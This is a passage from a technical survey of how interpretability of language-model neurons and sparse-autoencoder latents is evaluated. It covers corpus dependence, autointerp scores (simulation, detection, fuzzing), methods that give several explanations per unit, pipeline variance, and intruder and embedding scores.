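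Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. The top sentences for a single direction therefore lie in different places depending on the corpus. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. To test this, the team measured how closely the distances among top sentences matched those between nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets of top sentences with a pattern averaged 0.026, and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are close to 0, so the support for this explanation is modest.

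The annotators also introduced error, since the most generous of the six reported 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest about 0.6. Unusual sentences contributed too. The most atypical 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of that corpus's top activations, but the illusion persisted when the team removed the unusual sentences.

They also found that, for any two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. The conflicting labels therefore often describe different parts of the neuron's activation range. Pooling the corpora would not have solved this problem, because the top ten sentences would then have come mostly from whichever corpus activated the neuron more strongly.

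Some neurons did behave consistently. The team divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four. If the results for each corpus were independent, the rate for all four would be about 0.5%. The tokens that changed steadily along the most neurons were mostly function words such as "can", "is" and "are".

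*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) later explained the illusion differently, attributing it to "subtle polysemanticity". If that is right, neuron 221 really does respond to songs, dates and pockets, and splitting it should help. If the patterns instead come from the way BERT arranges sentences, a split could produce units that look tidy but mean no more than the original neuron. The result for random directions does not show which explanation is right, because a random direction also mixes whatever concepts the layer represents.

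### Later evidence on corpus dependence

A single corpus can also hide part of what a neuron does. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) collected up to 100 strongly activating examples for each neuron of GPT-2 small. For one neuron, examples of its main behaviour outnumbered examples of a rarer behaviour by almost 50 to 1. An evaluator who read ten of those examples at random would miss the rarer behaviour about four times in five.

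The closest recent test of corpus dependence, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), covers SAE latents. It scored latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used it to predict the latent's activations. On Pythia, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 on every corpus. But the scores of individual latents hardly agreed from one corpus to another, and stable differences between latents accounted for only 3% of the variance. The ten best latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would.

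Agreement was just as poor when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, so the poor agreement between corpora need not be another case of the BERT illusion. On a different score, which measures how well an explanation separates activating passages from others, agreement for Apertus's latents was higher across corpora (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than across draws from one corpus (0.07). The experiment therefore shows that scores for single latents are unstable, but not that the latents change meaning between corpora.

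Neurons that promote one particular next token may be less vulnerable. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that they should behave consistently whatever the context. As evidence, it reports that the top prompts for such neurons came from at least two of the Pile's component collections. But the study did not compare the neurons' behaviour on separate corpora, so it has not established that they behave consistently.

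The labels given to neurons in image models also depend on the probing set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two collections of annotated images, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Polysemanticity alone probably doesn't explain this, because the concept that matched a neuron on one collection usually scored below the standard cut-off on the other. The collections also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

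Corpus dependence therefore occurs in both kinds of model, but the two studies measured it too differently to show whether it is worse in text.

### Activating examples and the two sides of a unit

The reason for an activation is usually visible in a picture, but in text, the token on which a unit fires may not contain the reason. For example, a unit might respond to "it" only when the word refers to a company named forty words earlier. Language models that predict the next token compute each activation from the current token and all the earlier ones, so the cause can lie anywhere before the token but not after it.

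Passage length therefore matters. If the model reads only a short passage, the cause of a unit's activation must lie inside it, but units that respond to longer structures may never activate. Van der Ben and colleagues used sequences of 32 tokens, and Bağcı and colleagues used blocks of 128. Causes can also be distant in vision transformers, since each patch's vector draws on the rest of the picture. This is plausibly a bigger problem in text, but neither team measured how often distant causes occur.

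A language-model unit responds to some inputs, and its activity also makes some next tokens more likely. The inputs and the tokens can concern different topics. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words related to war. Neither the inputs nor the promoted words explain the unit alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

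Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how often a description of an SAE latent based on the text that activates it matches one based on the tokens it promotes. They used 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Promoted tokens express a broader version of the input concept | 23% |
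| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison included only descriptions that passed tests of both sides, so these shares may not hold for latents that are hard to describe.

The two kinds of description also do well on different tests. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the unit according to its description. For neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating text passed 86% of the time and those based on promoted tokens 71%. In the output test, a unit was amplified while the model wrote, and a judge model then had to pick the resulting text from three candidates. For one group of Gemma latents, descriptions based on activating text succeeded 49% of the time and those based on promoted tokens 57%, compared with 33% for guessing.

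*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a slight negative correlation between how well explanations predicted where latents were active and how well they predicted the latents' effects. A latent that looks incoherent from the contexts where it is active may therefore still have a clear effect on the output.

Whether a latent is easier to interpret from its input side or its output side can depend on its depth in the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared latents' weights with the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B uses for input and output tokens. In the earliest layers, many latents matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none matched a coherent group of output tokens. Input matches became negligible after the first third of the model, while output matches rose to more than half of the latents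 in the last layer. An evaluator who looks only at activating text may therefore underrate late latents. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, both kinds of match were most common in the first and last layers.

### Similarity and labels

A sentence encoder places passages on similar topics close together, much as an image encoder does with pictures. But a language-model unit may respond to syntax, formatting or position in a list rather than topic.

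Suppose a unit responds to the first word after a colon, and its four top passages come from two contracts and two recipes. An encoder that captures only topic gives each contract the vector (1, 0) and each recipe (0, 1). With equal weights, the C-Score is 1/3, the same as for the polysemantic dog-and-violin neuron, although this unit responds to only one thing. Conversely, a unit that responds to both colons and dates would score 1 if all four passages came from contracts.

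Real sentence encoders capture more than topic, and how often they make these errors when scoring units is still debated. The BERT study indirectly supports the concern. Its annotators found many patterns of form, including nested quotation marks, sentence fragments and very long sentences, and the most consistent neurons responded to function words.

Foote avoids an outside encoder by comparing passages using a neuron's contribution vectors. On GPT-2, including the neuron's weights in these vectors reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters are not necessarily more meaningful, however, and the only evidence that these contained fewer errors is Foote's informal impression. Using a score like this to evaluate DUNE would also be circular, because DUNE clusters the same kind of vectors.

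Units are also harder to label in text than in images. Image evaluators can use ImageNet's 1,000 classes or Broden, a combined data set that labels more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Linguists have inventories of parts of speech and grammatical relations, but no agreed list also covers citation formats, sarcasm and the opening lines of computer scripts. People evaluating language models therefore usually describe units in their own words.

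Such descriptions can be accurate without being specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 latents from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is natural, because the latents came from 18 layers and several layers may each represent plurals. But an evaluator cannot use that label to distinguish between the 101 latents.

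Even with a fixed inventory of concepts, a neuron's label can change with the image collection. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, neurons 9 and 181 were both labelled "plant" on one collection and "potted-plant" on the other. An inventory of image classes also does not cover everything that a self-supervised backbone such as DINOv2 may represent. The lack of an adequate inventory is therefore a problem for image evaluators too, although it is more serious for text.

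### Behaviour and inspection

An image classifier picks one class per picture, while a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and most passages have several reasonable continuations. Counting correct guesses would ignore most of the change in the model's predictions, so evaluators compare the full probability distributions before and after disentangling, often using KL divergence. Faithfulness losses in the two kinds of model therefore have no common scale. For example, a two-point fall in ImageNet accuracy does not correspond to any particular KL divergence.

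The test on text is better in one respect, because it uses next-token prediction, the task the language model was built for. DINOv2 does not classify images by itself, so its ImageNet accuracy also depends on an added classifier.

Text takes longer to inspect than images. A person can take in a grid of nine images at a glance. Nine passages of 128 tokens contain roughly 850 words, which would take about three or four minutes to read, and the reader must remember the first passage while reading the ninth. This estimate is based on ordinary reading speeds, not on a timed comparison of the two tasks.

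The BERT study shows that people often disagree about text. Its two annotators disagreed about whether a set had a pattern for 8% of the sets from neurons, 18% of those from random directions and 38% of the random sets. People's judgements of images can also be unreliable. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to identify which concepts from a list were present in an image, they recognised 72% of those present with a list of 8 concepts but only 57% with a list of 32.

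### Where text is easier

Evaluators have more control over text inputs than over images. To test whether a unit responds to plural nouns, an evaluator can change "the key is" to "the keys are" without changing the rest of the sentence. An equally precise change to a photograph takes much more work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that such controls must fit the claim being tested. A unit for a grammatical property should keep responding when the words change, though a unit for a particular word need not.

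Written inputs can also reveal responses that a corpus misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 SAEs that appeared "dead" because they had never activated on a large text collection. For each latent, they identified the tokens it would promote or suppress and used them to construct about 1,600 prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but only 9% of those in SAEs trained on the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Most of the latents that activated needed only one token after the marker that opens a text. An evaluator who relied on the original collection would have left these latents out of the scores.

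An evaluator can also estimate a latent's effect without running the model on any text. Multiplying the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores gives a list of the tokens the latent promotes. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the list included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng tested whether such lists predict what latents do. In each layer they studied, they took 100 latents with coherent lists and switched each one off on the text that activated it most. The score of the list's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparable latents without coherent lists, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13, so a coherent list is good evidence of a real effect.

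Liu and Deng counted only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 latents as having a coherent token list. This share depends on their cut-offs, which they set at the median values for one layer. Token lists also give little information about units that respond to something without a natural name, such as a position in the text.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of these differences are matters of degree. Image scores are proxies too, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not capture whether a unit represents a single concept. Image encoders miss some visual features, image labels are incomplete, and changing the image collection can change a neuron's label. Each of these problems is probably worse for text, but the studies so far don't show by how much.

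Language models differ in kind from backbones such as DINOv2 in how their units affect outputs. A language-model unit can change the probability of particular next tokens, whereas a backbone has no vocabulary of outputs, so its units' effects depend on the system that uses its representations. Image classifiers fall in between, because units in their last layers can promote particular classes. None of the monosemanticity scores from the image evaluation measures a unit's effect on the output. A unit that activates on varied passages may still have one consistent effect, and an evaluator who tests only what activates it would wrongly count it as polysemantic.

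## Scoring a unit by whether a written explanation predicts it

Because text has no agreed list of concepts, evaluators often write a short phrase describing what a language-model unit responds to, then test how well the phrase predicts the unit's activity. Language models do most of this work, since one SAE can have more latents than people could inspect. The resulting autointerp score is the usual measure of how interpretable SAE latents are.

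The evaluator runs a large collection of text through the model and records where the unit is active. A language model, the explainer, then reads some of the activating passages and writes an explanation of what they share. A judge, usually another language model, uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on text the explainer did not see.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues recorded the activations of SAE latents over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One latent's passages included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described them as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

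The choice of text also determines which latents can be scored. In a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the latents in each layer never activated on the 10 million tokens. When the team used text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% stayed inactive.

### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, using GPT-4 as both explainer and judge. In simulation, the judge takes the explanation and a passage as input and predicts the unit's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions carry no information.

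The team scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI suggests that a neuron may score poorly because it represents many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge must predict an activation for every token. Evaluators therefore use few passages, typically a mixture of the most strongly activating ones and random ones, so an explanation that ignores a neuron's weaker responses can still score well.

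### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less compute and require only yes-or-no answers from the judge. In detection, the judge is given the explanation and a set of whole, unmarked passages, and predicts which passages activate the unit. The score can be the share of correct answers or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one. If half the passages are activating, chance is 0.5 on both scales.

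In fuzzing, each passage has marked tokens, which are the activating tokens in some passages and other tokens in the rest. The judge decides which passages are marked correctly. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens, rather than the right contexts as in detection.

An explanation can score well at fuzzing and badly at detection. Suppose a latent activates on "it" only when the word refers to a company, but the explanation is just "the word 'it'". The judge will do well at fuzzing, because a mark on "it" is correct and a mark on "the" is not, but badly at detection, because many passages that don't activate the latent also contain "it".

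Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge would cost $5,500 by detection and $6,200 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $31,500 if the judge could predict a whole passage at once, and $219,000 if it had to work token by token. The savings let them test each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. They found that explanations written from only the strongest activations missed many of the weaker ones, a problem that testing on top passages alone would not reveal.

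The team also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations support using the scores to measure how well an explanation fits, but the raters did not judge whether the latents were monosemantic.

Yes-or-no tests suit SAE latents, which are zero on nearly all text. For ordinary neurons and DUNE's subunits, the evaluator must choose a threshold for "active", and the score may depend on that choice. Simulation needs no threshold and also uses the strength of each activation, so it may be the better test for these units even though it takes more compute.

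### One explanation for two concepts

Suppose a neuron responds to Korean text and HTTP requests. The test set contains 100 activating passages, 60 in Korean and 40 with HTTP requests, and 100 non-activating passages with neither. The explainer writes "Korean text", and the judge applies this explanation without error.

The judge finds 60 of the 100 activating passages, so recall is 60%. It also correctly rejects all 100 non-activating passages, so accuracy is (60 + 100) / 200, or 80%. The table compares this explanation with two others. We assume that the vague one, "foreign or technical text", also matches 30 of the non-activating passages. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no answers and the neuron's activity, as a simple stand-in for a simulation score.

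| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Foreign or technical text | 100% | 77% | 85% | 0.73 |
| Korean text or HTTP requests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The vague explanation scores higher than the precise one, although it would be almost useless on ordinary text. If one passage in 10,000 activates the neuron and the explanation also matches 30% of the others, the judge will raise about 3,000 false alarms for every correct detection. This imbalance doesn't show up when half the passages in the test set activate the neuron.

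The last row shows a more serious problem for measuring disentanglement. An explanation with an "or" in it gets a perfect score even though the neuron is still polysemantic. If a method splits the neuron cleanly into a Korean subunit and an HTTP subunit, each will also score 100%, so the score shows no improvement. A high autointerp score shows that someone can describe what the unit responds to, even if that is several unrelated concepts.

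A single description is therefore the wrong form for a polysemantic unit, because it must leave out a concept, become vague, or list several concepts in a way that the score does not reflect. One remedy is to restrict what an explanation may contain. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) replaces free text with a structured notation that is equally accurate and more consistent. The notation also makes a description's complexity measurable, so an evaluator could compare units' scores at equal complexity.

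### Several explanations per unit

Another remedy is to write a separate explanation for each concept. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations. A sentence encoder turns the excerpts into vectors, and k-means divides them into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster and writes one description per cluster.

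PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between its five descriptions of a unit, so a low value indicates a polysemantic unit. One GPT-2 XL neuron had appeared on an earlier list as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

To test whether a description is accurate, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that contain the described concept. They compute the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. They tested about 60 units in each of four models. The table compares PRISM with the best result from methods that produce one description per unit.

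| Units | Best single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five column makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five attempts would beat a single attempt even if all were guesses. An earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* measures this effect on GPT-2 XL by giving each neuron descriptions written for other neurons. The best of five random descriptions scored 0.65, about the same as the best single-description method. PRISM's 0.85 is clearly higher, so it finds real concepts. But on the Llama neurons, its average description is barely better than chance.

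PRISM's results for SAE latents are weak, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than latents. Paulo and colleagues instead found that latents scored much higher than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons at each token. The tests may explain the difference. PRISM averages a unit's activation over texts of up to 512 tokens, which dilutes the activity of a latent that responds to only a few of them. Its printed formula also counts ties as failures, so it penalises a latent that stays at zero on both kinds of text.

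The polysemanticity score has a different weakness because it compares descriptions instead of activations. Five vague descriptions may resemble each other even if the excerpts do not. Conversely, a unit that responds to punctuation or layout may look polysemantic if the sentence encoder sorts its excerpts by topic. Seven people who rated eight units mostly agreed with the score, but eight units are too few to show how often these errors occur.

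*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts vary. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". HDBSCAN, which DUNE also uses, then groups similar conditions. GPT-4o revises the explanation nearest the centre of each group for up to five rounds. In each round, it proposes eight new versions, and NeuronScope keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

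They tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below cover the four layers.

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. However, the numerical comparison covers only NeuronScope with and without revision, so it does not show that several explanations predict a neuron's activity better than one. NeuronScope also optimises each explanation for its own group of passages, which is an easier target than the neuron's whole activity.

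The concept counts are an unreliable measure of disentanglement because they sometimes reflect how finely GPT-4o divided a single concept. One Llama neuron received three explanations: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of any populated places. These are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. Another neuron received six explanations, nearly all about comments, symbols and unfinished code.

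### How much the score depends on the pipeline

When van der Ben and colleagues compared latents' scores across four corpora, they also varied other parts of the pipeline. They used five random draws of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini), three paraphrases of every explanation, and three SAE architectures. Most conditions covered about 250 latents. They always used Gemini Flash as the judge and studied one layer per model.

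They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept, and the score is high if the latent is more active on the passages that express it. The table shows the percentage of variance each choice explained, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
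|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of passages | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording of the explanation | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Architecture, which researchers usually want to compare, explained at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight cases. Corpus and draw together explained most of the variance for every score except fuzzing on Apertus. If two papers report different average scores for their SAEs, the difference may therefore come mainly from the text they used.

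The percentages divide up only the variance from these five sources, so they leave out differences between latents and don't show how large that variance is. They also depend on how widely the team varied each choice. The corpora ranged from web text to computer code, while the two explainers were similar small models, so a wider range of explainers would probably have had a larger share. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation in Pythia.

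The average simulation score on Pythia varied surprisingly widely between draws. It was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 latents and a typical spread of about 0.25, independent draws should change the average by only about 0.02. Something common to all the latents must have changed between draws, most likely the text used for scoring. One latent received nearly identical explanations in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65.

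Part of this instability may come from the study's version of simulation. Under the printed prompt, the judge gives one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation is calculated from far fewer values than in Bills and colleagues' method.

Fuzzing looks unreliable here, although it agreed best with people in the earlier work. When only the wording of an explanation changed, the agreement between a latent's fuzzing scores was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for detection and simulation. But Pythia's average fuzzing scores were only 0.53 to 0.57, barely above chance. When almost every explanation scores near chance, the test cannot rank latents consistently, so the problem may lie in this implementation more than in fuzzing itself.

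Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and treating agreement below 0.5 as a warning. Someone comparing DUNE's subunits with SAE latents should also use the same corpus, selection rule, explainer and judge for both, and report how much the difference between their scores varies across draws.

### Incoherent units, poor explainers and poor judges

A low score may mean that the unit responds to unrelated things, that the explainer missed a pattern, or that the judge misapplied a good explanation. The evaluator can separate these causes by changing one part of the pipeline at a time.

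| What to change | What to keep fixed | Likely cause if the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger judge, or a person | Explanation and test passages | Poor judge |
| Use a stronger explainer, or let it test and revise its ideas | Judge and test passages | Poor explainer |
| Explain and score each cluster of passages separately | Explainer and judge | Unit responds to several concepts |

The judge's ability affects the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges gave lower scores, even on detection and fuzzing. With the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama 70B, but the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar. Simulation scores from different judges are therefore especially hard to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so their percentages don't reflect variation between judges.

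Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person scored about equally well, which suggests that replacing one competent explainer with another gains little. Letting the explainer test its explanations seems to help more. OpenAI reports higher scores after GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's response. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also improves on one-shot explanations, using an agent that proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with targeted prompts. Some units that score badly after a single attempt are therefore easier to explain than that score suggests.

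To test the unit itself, an evaluator should compare the clusters with random groups of the same size, because almost any set of passages becomes easier to describe when divided into smaller groups. If separate explanations work well on new passages from each cluster and random grouping gives no such gain, the unit is probably polysemantic. If no explainer or judge does well even on the clusters, the unit may be incoherent, or it may respond to something that is hard to put into words. Scores that need no written explanation, such as the intruder score, can help distinguish these cases.

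Longer passages and tests of a unit's effects can also show that a low-scoring unit is coherent. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma latent that had a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple description of the text that activates it. When they activated it artificially, the model produced words associated with reputation.

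## Scoring a unit without writing an explanation

Evaluators can score a unit without an explainer by working directly with the passages that activate it, or by measuring how its activations differ between labelled concepts.

### Finding the intruder

In intruder detection, a judge sees several passages that activate a unit and one intruder that does not, and must find the intruder. If the activating passages have something in common, the judge can do this without naming it. The intruder score is the fraction of tests the judge gets right.

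Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder test in 2009 to check whether the word lists produced by topic models made sense to people. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They used an early sparse autoencoder to turn 300 numbers per word into 1,000 sparser ones. For each position they tested in the list, crowd workers saw the four words with the highest values and one intruder, which had a low value at that position but a high value at another. The workers found the intruder 68% to 75% of the time for SPINE's numbers and 23% to 26% of the time for the original ones, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

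*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses the same five-option format with passages of 32 tokens. Four passages activate the latent, and the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Markers highlight the activating tokens in the four passages and an equal number of random tokens in the intruder. The main experiment covers 105 latents from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

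The two researchers took the test themselves and found the intruder 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. This is close agreement, given that each latent's human score comes from only 10 to 20 tests and could easily be off by ten points or more. Llama 3.1 8B was a much poorer judge, with an accuracy of 27% and a correlation of 0.52. So even without an explainer, a low intruder score can result from a weak judge.

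### What a polysemantic neuron scores

Suppose a neuron responds equally often to Korean text and HTTP requests, and the judge recognises both but doesn't know that the same neuron responds to them. The judge looks for a passage unlike all the others and, if there are several, guesses among them.

| How the four activating passages divide | Probability | Passages unlike all the others | Chance of finding the intruder |
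|---|---|---|---|
| All from one concept | 1/8 | The intruder | 100% |
| Three and one | 1/2 | The intruder and one activating passage | 50% |
| Two and two | 3/8 | The intruder | 100% |

The neuron's expected score is 75%. With three equally common concepts it would be 56%, and with very many it would approach 20%. After a clean split, every subunit would score 100%. The intruder score can therefore rise when an explanation score doesn't, if the explanation is a list of the concepts joined by "or".

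But 75% is higher than the average of 64% that Paulo and Belrose measured for SAE latents. A neuron with two clear concepts can score higher than a latent with one vague concept, so a middling score is not enough to tell whether a unit is polysemantic.

### Strong and weak activations

Paulo and Belrose sort a latent's activating passages into deciles by activation strength and take all four passages in a test from the same decile. The latent's score is the average over deciles. People found the intruder 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile but still clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile.

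Sampling by decile keeps the strongest activations from inflating the score, but it can hide polysemanticity. If a neuron responds strongly to Korean and weakly to HTTP requests, each test will contain only one of the two concepts, and the neuron may score close to 100%.

Another version of the test can reveal this kind of mixture. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a latent represents a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak activations should look alike and the judge should score about 20%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% when it had to find one passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and all-or-nothing. A latent could still be monosemantic if it represents one concept that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is.

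In the reverse test, which hid one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. This may be because weak activations are more varied, so the strong passage looks typical and one of the weak ones looks out of place.

### Shortcuts in the intruder test

The judge may find the intruder without identifying what activates the unit. Suppose a latent responds to closing brackets, and all four activating passages are computer code. If the intruder is a recipe, the judge can pick it out by topic alone. The latent gets a perfect score, but the test hasn't shown whether it responds to brackets, code or something else.

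Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much such shortcuts matter in a model that predicts protein structure. Each passage was a stretch of 33 amino acids with the activating ones highlighted. In 5,640 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder 34% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted scored 36%. In the 150 tests where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other passages, Claude scored 15%, no better than guessing.

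The prompt told Claude to start with the identity of the amino acids, which probably strengthened the effect, and results on proteins may not carry over to text. But a language model could have a similar problem. If a latent responds to "it" only when the word refers to a company, a judge can succeed just by looking for the highlighted "it". Testing whether context matters requires an intruder that contains a highlighted "it" with another meaning.

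The highlighting can also reveal which passage is the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centred each genuine passage on the latent's peak activation. When they simulated placing the intruder's highlights at random, a rule that used only highlight positions scored 80%. Copying the positions from another of the latent's passages reduced this to 20%. Paulo and Belrose also highlight random tokens in the intruder, so their judges may have had a similar clue, though its strength would depend on how they cut the passages.

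Several smaller choices affected the protein results too:

- **Length of the answer.** On 20 latents known to detect particular amino acids, Claude scored 17% when limited to 16 tokens of output and 97% when allowed 512.
- **Position of the intruder.** Claude's accuracy was 28% when the intruder came first and 40% when it came last.
- **Pass mark.** Of 141 latents, 61 scored significantly above chance, but only 17 reached the 50% that the team required to call a latent interpretable.

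### Comparing passages with a text encoder

The embedding score replaces the judge with a text encoder. The evaluator collects a set of activating passages and a set of non-activating ones, then takes a new passage q and computes

s(q) = average cosine similarity of q to the activating set − average cosine similarity of q to the non-activating set.

The score is the AUC for ranking new passages by s, so chance is 0.5.

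Scoring with an encoder takes little compute because encoders are small and do not generate text. In the 2025 preprint of Paulo and Belrose's paper, the encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22 million parameters. Llama 3.1 70B has about 3,000 times as many. But the encoder's scores agreed with human intruder scores much less than a language-model judge's scores did. The table gives each score's correlation with the human intruder score in the preprint and in the published version.

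| Score | Preprint (56 latents) | Published version (about 105 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder, language-model judge | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding, off-the-shelf encoder | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Embedding, fine-tuned encoder | not tested | 0.78 |

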